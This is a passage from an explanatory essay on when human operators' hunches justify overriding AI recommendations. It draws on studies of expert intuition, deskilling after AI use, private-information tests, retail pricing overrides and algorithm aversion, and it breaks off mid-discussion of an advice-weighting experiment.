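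The middle range has shrunk since Kahneman and Klein wrote in 2009. Most of the comparisons they relied on used simple formulas, whereas current AI can learn from images and free text. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through six complex written cases. Doctors with conventional resources had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 74%. GPT-4, now several generations old, scored 92% on its own.

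Valid cues and plentiful, accurate outcomes are good for training AI as well as intuition. An operator can therefore meet both conditions and still have nothing to add by overriding the AI, because it has learned the same cues and applies them more consistently. The conditions help establish whether a hunch contains information about the case, but not whether the AI has already used that information.

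### Why confidence is a poor guide

Even when operators feel sure of a hunch, they can't tell from that feeling alone whether it comes from skill. Kahneman and Klein report that confidence often depends on the consistency of the available information, not its quality. Several weak clues that all repeat the same point can therefore make a person very confident.

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He watched them in field tests, interviewed them, and felt sure that he knew each one and could predict how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

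People often fail to check a confident answer even when checking is easy. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half of students at Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave a wrong intuitive answer, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective universities.

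Larrick and Feiler report that when people say they are 90% sure of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. An equally overconfident operator who feels 90% sure that the AI is wrong would still do well to override it if a wrong override and a wrong acceptance would do equal harm. The danger is greater when a wrong override would do far more harm. If an override is justified only when the AI is at least 80% likely to be wrong, this operator would feel sure enough to override even though a 70% chance of being right is too low to justify it.

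Some professions do much better. When American meteorologists in the 1970s said there was a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses are also close to perfectly calibrated.

Kahneman and Klein add that people in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error seem to know the limits of their expertise. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to make judgements outside their field. This is Klein's impression of the experts he has studied, not a measured result, but it fits the data on forecasters. In such professions, a person's confidence may be worth including in the decision. But a forecaster who is well calibrated about rain may be poorly calibrated about when an AI's rain forecast is wrong, because that is a different judgement and needs its own track record.

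### Applying the conditions to one operator

The two conditions are more useful as questions about one operator making one type of decision. For example, a forecaster might override an AI's prediction of whether it will rain tomorrow, or a manager might reject an applicant an AI recommended hiring.

| Question | Forecaster | Hiring manager |
|---|---|---|
| Do cues that the operator can observe predict the outcome? | Yes: air pressure, wind and distant weather | Weakly: many hidden factors affect performance at work |
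| How much practice does the operator get at this decision? | A forecast every day for years | Far less, and the jobs differ |
| Is the feedback quick and clear? | Yes, within 24 hours | No, it takes months and depends on who rates the work |
| Does the operator learn the outcome after either choice? | Yes | No, rejected applicants go elsewhere |
| Can the decision itself change the outcome? | No | Yes, a favoured recruit may get more help |

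Suppose the AI makes 300 forecasts and gets 45 of them wrong. The forecaster records each hunch before the weather arrives. She has a hunch that the AI is wrong in 27 of the 45 wrong forecasts (60%) and in 17 of the 255 right ones (about 7%), so her hunches have a likelihood ratio of 9. At this error rate, overriding improves accuracy if the ratio is above 255/45, or about 5.7. If she acted on every hunch, she would correct 27 forecasts and spoil 17, raising accuracy from 85% to about 88%. She would need a separate record for hail, where her hunches might be much less reliable.

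Suppose the AI recommends 100 applicants, of whom 80 would do well in the job. The manager rejects 20 of the 100 because something feels wrong. If his hunches are good, perhaps 12 of those 20 would have done badly. The likelihood ratio is then 6, above the 4 he needs, and 72 of the 80 people he hires do well. If his hunches are worthless, he turns away 16 good applicants to avoid 4 bad ones, and only 64 of the 80 people he hires do well.

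Either way, the manager sees that most of the people he hired are doing well, and he can easily credit his own judgement. He never sees how the 20 people he rejected would have done, so he can't tell whether he was right about them. To find out, the firm would have to hire some of them anyway, or learn from another source how often the AI's recommendations succeed. Until then, his hunch is a better reason to interview a candidate again than to reject one. The forecaster, by contrast, already has a record that justifies an override.

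### How installing AI changes the conditions

An operator who passes this test before starting to work with an AI may fail it a few years later, because even if the cues are still valid, the operator gets less practice using them. If the AI takes over the routine cases, the operator sees fewer cases. Operators also lose practice on the remaining cases if the AI gives its answer first, because they no longer have to form a judgement.

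Using an AI also changes the feedback operators get. When operators accept a recommendation and it works out, they learn that the AI was right but not what they would have decided without it. The AI can also change the outcomes that operators learn from. Suppose it warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, nurses treat the patient, and the patient stays well. The warning then looks like a false alarm, and a nurse who sees many such cases may learn to distrust correct warnings. Hogarth calls an environment wicked when its feedback misleads people in this way, which can happen even when nobody has made a mistake.

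*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adopts three terms for the possible damage. Deskilling is losing an ability. Never-skilling is failing to develop one because AI does the work that would have built it. Mis-skilling is learning the AI's errors as if they were correct.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants where a control system ran the process and a person took over when something went wrong. An experienced operator controlling a process by hand makes few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced operator overshoots in both directions. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one.

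An operator who is out of practice will also find it hard to tell whether a strange response from the process comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment. Klein's fire officers got their best warnings when events violated their expectations, and this kind of warning would be less reliable for such an operator. People usually have to take over when something unusual is happening, so they lack practice when they need more skill than normal.

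Bainbridge thought that judgement would suffer in the same way. People retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Operators also need a current picture of the process. Those who controlled plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system has no time for that. The automation may also have compensated for a fault, hiding its early signs until the fault was beyond control.

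She added that operators of the first automated plants might be relying on skills they had acquired under manual control, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. Her paper is an argument about what should happen, supported by studies of plant operators and of attention. It does not measure how quickly expert judgement decays.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021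 and then used it on some days but not others.

The researchers compared examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's help become less motivated and less focused without it.

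Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not rule out other differences between the two groups. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which a heavier workload could have shortened.

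With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors' unaided performance had already declined. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would have dropped both with and without AI. The average number per examination of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

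A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They measured skill by the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

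| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group performed significantly differently after using the AI than before. Some inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14), so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group. They were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

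Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that could reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Regular access to AI may make doctors less vigilant without it, and the effect may fade once they stop using it. If so, the Polish doctors had picked up a habit rather than lost an ability. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied much on AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced.

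Sánchez's review, published in October 2026, found direct evidence on skill retention only in the Polish study, although the Norwegian trial had appeared in June. It classified the decline as an early signal from a single study with a weak design. The Norwegian result makes a lasting loss of that size less likely, but it provides little evidence about most operators, who will keep using AI every day.

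### Experiments on learning and persistence

Experiments outside medicine can randomly assign people to use AI, which makes cause and effect clearer. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the second, 585 participants solved fraction problems, and about half of the participants had an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Those who had used AI solved 71%, compared with 77% in the control group.

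The drop was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways, although all the groups had performed similarly on a pretest. The session took about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to lose the ability to add fractions, so the result may mainly reflect missed practice and lower motivation.

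Longer studies with students suggest the same thing. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with unrestricted access did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version designed to tutor students, instead of simply giving answers, largely removed the harm. It also cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues that found no later loss of skill, and cautions that none of these results establishes a lasting loss.

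An operator's accuracy with an AI is poor evidence of how well that operator could recognise its mistakes. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar problem with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. But the speed of those who used the AI consistently overestimated how well they did without it.

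The experiments support never-skilling more than deskilling. Students who get answers from AI while learning often learn less, whereas the evidence that veterans lose what they know rests mainly on the Polish study. This fits Bainbridge's warning about generations. A hospital whose senior doctors trained before AI may find their hunches useful for years, but not those of their successors. It would have to measure the newer doctors' hunches separately, because a likelihood ratio estimated from their seniors would not apply to them.

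To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator where that was impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also expected that the best automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because they rarely need human help and so give operators the least practice.

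## What the operator may know that the AI does not

An operator's override deserves more trust when the operator knows something relevant that the AI was not given. Even well-trained intuition can add nothing if the AI has learned the same cues.

### Broken legs

In 1954 Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a certain professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. It leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data used to build it. Such a rare, decisive fact is called a broken-leg cue.

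Meehl accepted that people should override a formula in such a case, but he warned that they think they have found one far too often. The professor's plaster cast is indisputable and its implication is obvious, but a clinician who finds a patient "evasive" has to judge whether the evasiveness is real and then guess what it predicts. In a 1989 review of the evidence, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to make exceptions to a formula introduce more errors than they correct.

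Suppose an AI is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000, and 10 of those errors are due to real broken legs. An operator who spots all 10 and overrides nothing else raises accuracy from 95% to 96%. Now suppose the operator also mistakenly sees broken legs in 30 other cases. The AI is wrong in about 4% of the remaining cases, so roughly one of those 30 overrides will be right by luck and 29 will be wrong. Accuracy drops to 93.2%, even though the operator caught every real broken leg.

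### Missing facts, faulty inputs and a changed world

Private information is relevant information about a case that the operator has and the AI lacks. For example, emergency doctors use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to help decide whether a patient with bleeding in the gut needs to stay in hospital. The score combines nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, but leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, point out that the patient's electronic record may not mention blood thinners either, so a doctor may have to ask.

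An operator may also know that one of the AI's inputs is wrong or doubtful. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in American pretrial decisions, many of them officers who calculate defendants' risk scores. In Virginia, defendants generally count as employed if they work 20 hours a week. One officer thought work not reported for tax should count too, because he believed the point was whether a job structured the person's time. In another state, a manager complained that the authorities had told local offices to fill in the software's fields however made most sense to them. Someone who knows how an office fills in these fields has reasons to doubt a score that are unavailable to a judge who sees only the total.

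Finally, the world may have changed since the AI was trained. A fashion buyer may notice that a style has gone out of favour before the sales figures show it. Each kind of knowledge calls for a different response.

| What the operator knows | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact about the case | The patient takes blood thinners | Override in this case |
| An input is wrong | The system lists a working defendant as unemployed | Correct the input and run the system again |
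| The world has changed | A style has suddenly gone out of fashion | Override in all the affected cases and tell whoever maintains the system |

Many overrides involve none of these; the operator has the same facts as the AI but weighs them differently. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied managers at the clothing retailer Zara who received price recommendations for clearance sales. Before the system arrived, the managers had set prices largely by how long the stock would last, and they kept doing so afterwards. Each extra week needed to clear the stock was associated with a 2.3% higher probability that they would depart from the recommendation. The system already took stock into account, so overriding it out of habit added no new information.

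Operators can also count the same fact twice. Suppose an AI puts a patient's risk of a disease at 30% after accounting for the patient's smoking. A doctor who knows that smoking doubles the odds, and doubles the AI's odds for that reason, will arrive at 46%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls ignoring this kind of overlap "correlation neglect". In its model, the value of AI advice depends on what it adds to what the person already knows. Likewise, an override should rest only on what the operator can add to the AI's answer.

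### A test for private information

Comparing an expert's accuracy with an algorithm's does not reveal whether the expert has information the algorithm lacks. Alur and colleagues imagine an outcome that depends on two quantities, X and U, plus chance. The algorithm makes the best possible prediction from X alone. The expert sees both quantities, but notices only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm can be far more accurate, even though the expert knows something about U that no algorithm could learn from X.

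Alur and colleagues therefore ask whether an expert's judgements still predict outcomes among cases that look the same to the algorithm. If the expert has nothing to add, then for cases with the same inputs X, the judgement Ŷ is unrelated to the outcome Y. Statisticians write this as Y ⊥ Ŷ | X. The test checks it as follows:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
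2. Count how many of the expert's judgements in these pairs were wrong.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two judgements, so that each case gets the one meant for the other.
4. Count the errors again, then repeat the coin tosses and the count many times.
5. Find how often the shuffled judgements beat the real ones, counting ties as half. If this is rare, the expert was probably using information beyond the inputs.

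Suppose we have 100 pairs of patients. In 94 pairs, swapping the doctor's decisions between the two patients makes no difference, because the doctor treated both alike or both had the same outcome. In each of the other six, the doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of them turned out to need the hospital. The doctor chose correctly in five of the six. Coin tosses would get all six right 1 time in 64 and exactly five right 6 times in 64. Counting ties with the doctor's score as half gives 4 in 64, or about 6%, so the result is suggestive but could easily be luck. If the doctor had chosen correctly in 42 of 44 such pairs, luck would be a very unlikely explanation.

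Both sets of counts come from a test that Alur and colleagues ran on 3,617 patients with gut bleeding at three American hospitals. The smaller counts are from 100 pairs and the larger from 1,000. They classed a patient as needing the hospital if the patient had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was back in hospital within 30 days. A separate specialist usually decided on the treatment, so admission itself was less likely to have produced the outcome.

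The doctors clearly knew something that the nine inputs left out, but their decisions were less accurate overall than simple rules based on the score.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Decisions that were right | Patients needing hospital who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Rule: admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Rule: admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

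The doctors admitted nearly everyone, presumably because sending home a patient who is bleeding badly is a much worse mistake than admitting one who could safely go home. As a result, only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were informative. The test can show that doctors have private information, but not that it is useful often enough to justify giving them full discretion.

The test also needs closely matched cases, which are hard to find when an algorithm has many inputs. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by sorting patients into groups within which no algorithm of a chosen type could predict well who would do badly. The paper proves that experts can improve on all such algorithms if their judgements still predict outcomes within a group. If the covariance between judgement and outcome is c, a simple formula based on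 the judgement reduces the mean squared error by at least 4c², less a small allowance for imperfect grouping. With a covariance of 0.05, the reduction would be at least 0.01 before that allowance.

Algorithms that applied up to three criteria in sequence sorted the same patients into seven groups. The doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within groups. But across the 724 patients held back for testing, adding those decisions reduced the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a significant improvement.

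The doctors' judgement was most useful in one group of patients. Alur and colleagues calculated what would happen if doctors decided only for that group and an algorithm decided for the other 86% of patients. Among patients who did not need the hospital, the share admitted would fall from 77% to 54%. But the policy would also send home about 23 more of every 1,000 patients who did need it. It would admit 97.4% of them, below the 99% that clinical guidelines expect. Whether the policy is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which the test does not settle.

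### College advisors

Advising differs from triage because advisors try to change the outcome as well as predict it. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to advising at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk and advisors decided how to help them. That decision is broader than whether to override a recommendation.

The data came from a randomised trial that began in 2016, in which 520 students received intensive advising supported by the software and 517 received the university's usual advising. The first group's grade average was 0.16 points higher after four years, and its graduation rate was 7% higher after six. Eleven institutions took part in the wider trial, but only Georgia State found significant benefits. Several others struggled to put the advising into practice, so the software was probably not enough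 by itself.

Five advisors recorded 5,269 meetings with these students and noted which of 20 standard actions they took. Schechtman and colleagues matched students who had been similar at enrolment and checked whether the advisors' actions still predicted the students' grades or their return the next term. They looked for both positive and negative links, because a good advisor may concentrate on students in trouble, and a helpful action can then be associated with low grades.

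Five of the 20 actions passed the test. Students whose advisors developed a degree plan with them tended to have high grades, and those who received a recommended schedule were more likely to return. Students tended to have lower grades if their advisors corrected their schedule, warned them about their progress towards the degree or told them to make an appointment. These five actions made up 67% of the advisors' interventions, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the interventions were plausibly targeted using information the algorithm lacked.

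That estimate is weaker than it sounds because it includes every use of an action that passed, whether or not the advisor had private information that time. An action could also pass because it worked equally well for everyone, or because students had asked for it. Students who ask about next term's schedule, for example, are probably planning to come back anyway. The matching also relied on what the university knew at enrolment, so an advisor who looked up last term's grades would seem to have private information.

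The advisors' notes give more direct evidence. One student had a health condition and needed classrooms close together. Another had no permanent home. Advisors also sometimes disagreed with students, as when a student wanted a break from mathematics and the advisor urged them to take the course to stay on track. But much of what guided the advisors was less private. Of the 166 reasons they gave for telling students to make an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement, such as missing an earlier appointment, which software could easily track.

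### Child-welfare screeners and the wrong scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score for calls to its child-welfare hotline. The score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects how likely a child is to be removed from home or someone is to report the family again. Hotline workers decide whether to investigate, but if the score for risk of removal is 18 or above, they need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

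A software fault then gave the model some wrong values, often a zero where the family had a record. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores workers should have seen and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Workers' decisions had changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

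The county discovered the fault only later, but workers could respond to a wrong score without knowing the cause, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves. A low score for a family with a long history would have looked odd, much as a fire that does not respond to water looks odd to a fire officer.

Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so, which limits what we can learn from the episode about serious errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues also judged the workers against the recalculated score rather than what later happened to the children. Their study is good evidence that people with access to the underlying records can notice faulty inputs, but it does not show how many children the workers' overrides protected.

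### Overrides in business

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts to measure how profitability changed when merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing.

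Merchants' private information would explain this pattern. A part that is just catching on has little sales history, but a merchant may know that a popular car is reaching the age when the part wears out. For an established part, the sales history already reflects most of what the merchant knows.

The size and direction of an override can also suggest how good it is. In 2009 Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues published a study of more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies, where planners could adjust a computer's prediction of demand. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

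A planner probably needs a definite reason, such as the loss of a big customer, to make a large change, whereas small changes may be just tinkering. Upward changes may reflect hope. But planners chose which forecasts to adjust, so simply telling them to make bigger changes would not necessarily improve results. The pattern also does not hold everywhere. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a study by Tan and Staats in which departures helped only when they were small.

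The largest experiments took place at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets a price for each product in each country, and managers who specialise in a category such as men's boots can impose a deeper discount. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, blocked these overrides for a random selection of items and compared the results with those for items where the discounts went ahead. The effects below are for items that managers had tried to discount.

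| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Products in the experiment | 32,897 | About 650,000 |
| Countries | 12 | 8 |
| Duration | 15 days | 13 days |
| Overrides blocked | Only from the half expected to do worst | All |
| Effect of blocking on prices | +30% | +14% |
| Effect of blocking on revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Effect of blocking on profit | +237% | No significant change |

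The overall result of the second experiment averaged together good and bad overrides. Before the experiment began, the researchers had a way to rank overrides. They compared the profit margin that the company's forecasts predicted at the manager's price with the margin predicted at the algorithm's price. Blocking the better-ranked half reduced profit, so those overrides had been making money. Blocking the other half seemed to increase profit, but the difference was not statistically significant.

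Managers know about trends before the algorithm detects them, but they apply the same discount in every country, while the algorithm adjusts the discount for each market. This helps explain how the same managers could make both good and bad overrides.

The company's forecasts could identify good overrides even though its algorithm had chosen different prices. If the managers' advantage were entirely private information, the forecasts would have missed it. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the algorithm's safety limits, such as a cap on how far a price can change in a week. Managers can exceed these limits, so some of the profitable overrides may have come from their freedom to act on what the system had already predicted. The experiments were too short to show what happened to stock that stayed unsold after the company blocked a discount.

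Private information does not guarantee a better decision. Huelden and colleagues cite an observational study of hotel pricing by Garcia and colleagues. Managers in that study had private information, or thought they had, but did not necessarily set better prices than the algorithm recommended.

### Giving private information the right weight

People would gain most from private information if they relied on it heavily when it was valuable and otherwise followed the AI. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong find that people tend instead to split the difference in much the same way every time. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2026), they call this naïve advice weighting. The person's final prediction is

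w × own prediction + (1 − w) × algorithm's prediction,

where the weight w stays constant, whether or not the person has valuable private information.

Suppose a baker and an algorithm each predict how many loaves a shop will sell. On an ordinary day, the algorithm correctly predicts 100 and the baker guesses 120. On another day, the algorithm again predicts 100, but the baker knows that a street festival will bring crowds and correctly predicts 200. If the baker always averages the two predictions, the results are 110 and 150. The first is 10 too high because the baker gave weight to an unfounded guess, and the second is 50 too low because the baker gave too little weight to the festival. A different fixed weight would reduce one error but increase the other, so the baker has to change the weight from day to day.

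An operator can't average a yes-or-no recommendation with their own judgment, but they can make a similar mistake by being as ready to override the AI when they have no new information as when they do. They would then reject some good recommendations and accept some bad ones despite having decisive information that the AI lacked.

People may find it hard to adjust how much weight they give the AI because they misjudge their own information. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people who checked facts with AI assistance gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was rather than because they underestimated the AI. If this holds for other operators, showing them their own record will help more than showing them evidence of the AI's accuracy.

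A simple check before an override is to ask what information the operator has that the AI lacked. If the operator can name a fact, they can then ask how reliable it is and how much it should change the answer. An operator who can't name one may still have noticed something real, as the neonatal nurses did, but the hunch then deserves trust only if similar hunches have a good track record.

### When the AI can read the notes

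Most of the systems in these studies used limited, structured data. The bleeding score had nine inputs, and the child-welfare tool relied on administrative records. Current AI models can also read scans, doctors' notes and transcripts of conversations. Private information is what the operator knows beyond the AI's inputs, so the operator has less of it when the AI has more inputs. A doctor who learns that a patient takes blood thinners has an advantage over the nine-item score, but not over a model that has read the doctor's note of the conversation.

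Much of what the college advisors knew was also in their notes, including the health condition and the lack of a permanent home. A language model could have read these notes, but an advisor had to learn the information first. Schechtman and colleagues argue that students may disclose sensitive matters only to someone they have a relationship with, and that putting more of this information into databases would threaten students' privacy. They also expected language models to struggle with rare cases, but they wrote that in July 2025, and current models are much more capable. If they are right about disclosure, people may increasingly contribute by gathering information for the AI instead of overriding its answer.

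An operator can often give a conversational system the missing fact and ask again. If the AI changes its recommendation, there is no need to override it. If it does not, the operator can no longer justify an override by saying that the AI lacked the fact. They must instead believe that the AI gave the fact too little weight, which is harder to argue when the system is usually right. The AI's agreement is also not independent confirmation if it has already seen the operator's opinion, as when it reads a doctor's suspicion in the notes and reaches the same diagnosis.

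Access to more sources should also help AI systems catch faulty inputs, for example by flagging that a defendant listed as unemployed mentioned a job in an interview. A model that can search the news may have information about recent changes almost as soon as the operator does. But the extra sources can contain errors too, and the operator can still check things nobody has recorded. A doctor can examine the patient again, and a hotline worker can call a school.

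Hunches that operators can't explain may be the last part of their advantage to disappear, because they can't type in a cue that they can't name. Even this part may shrink if cameras and microphones capture what an experienced nurse sees and hears. What remains will be harder to measure, since no two patients have the same scans and notes, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that suitable groups can be difficult to form for complex algorithms. A hospital that has shown its doctors know things a nine-item score doesn't capture would have to test them again before assuming the same about a model that uses the whole record.

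## Why operators reject good recommendations

Operators sometimes reject good advice even when they have no information the system lacks. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people reject an algorithm they have reason to think is more accurate than they are. In some experiments, people lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but in others they prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. Some systems also give so many false alarms that it is sensible to reject most of their warnings.

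### Seeing the algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read facts about real past students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts, so participants had no relevant information that the model lacked.

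One group made 15 practice predictions and saw the right answers. A second group saw the model's predictions and the right answers, a third saw both sets of predictions, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on all of the next ten students, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the right answer.

People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, although its forecasts were more accurate than the human ones. Human predictions had 15% to 29% more error than the model's in this task, and 90% to 97% more in another task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Of the 741 people across the five experiments who saw both sets of predictions, 610 (83%) had seen the model outperform the human, but they were still among the least likely to bet on it.

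Participants lost more confidence in the model after seeing its errors than in themselves after seeing their own. In the first experiment, those who had skipped the practice rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.63 among those who had seen the model's predictions and their own. Confidence in their own predictions was almost the same in the two groups (2.70 and 2.66).

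Some of the lost confidence was a reasonable correction. In the largest experiment, people who had not seen the model perform expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. Those who had seen it perform lowered their estimate to about 15. Their mistake was to rely instead on people, who got only about 2 exactly right. Even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, only 55% bet on it if they had seen it perform, compared with 63% if they had not.

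Pride in their own judgement can't fully explain why people reject the model. In the last experiment, participants chose between the model's predictions and another person's, and seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it. But they chose it more often than participants in the first experiment, who were choosing between the model's predictions and their own.

Participants thought the model was better than people at weighing facts consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but worse at learning from mistakes and spotting underrated candidates. An operator with these beliefs might accept that an AI is better on average and still expect to beat it on the case at hand.

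Participants in the experiments chose a forecaster for the whole batch before seeing the cases, whereas an operator can usually accept one recommendation and reject the next. The stakes were also low. In the first experiment, the model's predictions would have earned participants an average of only 40 cents more than their own.

### The effect of a little control

A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could adjust it. Participants predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then had them choose between the model and their own predictions. Some participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose it.

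| What participants could change | Chose the model, laboratory (288 people) | Chose the model, online (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Each forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Each forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Each forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |
| Half the forecasts, by any amount | 73% | Not tested |

The option to adjust forecasts by up to 2 percentiles attracted almost as many people as the option to adjust them by up to 10, although a 2-percentile change can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5. Participants with the smaller allowance did not use all of it, changing forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average. They seem to have wanted some influence over the result, but not to have cared much about the amount.

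People who could make small adjustments were more accurate than those who could make none, because more of them used the model. Greater freedom did not reliably improve accuracy. In a version with the airline task, 77% of participants chose the model when they could change half its forecasts by any amount, compared with 47% when they could change nothing. But the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because those who could make unlimited changes made large ones, which reduced the benefit of using the model.

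This remedy suits numerical recommendations, such as prices or doses, but a recommendation to detain or release a defendant can't be adjusted by 2 percentiles.

### When people prefer an algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often rely more on advice if they think it comes from an algorithm. In an experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, then all saw the same estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the estimate, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

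Participants then guessed again. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person had moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

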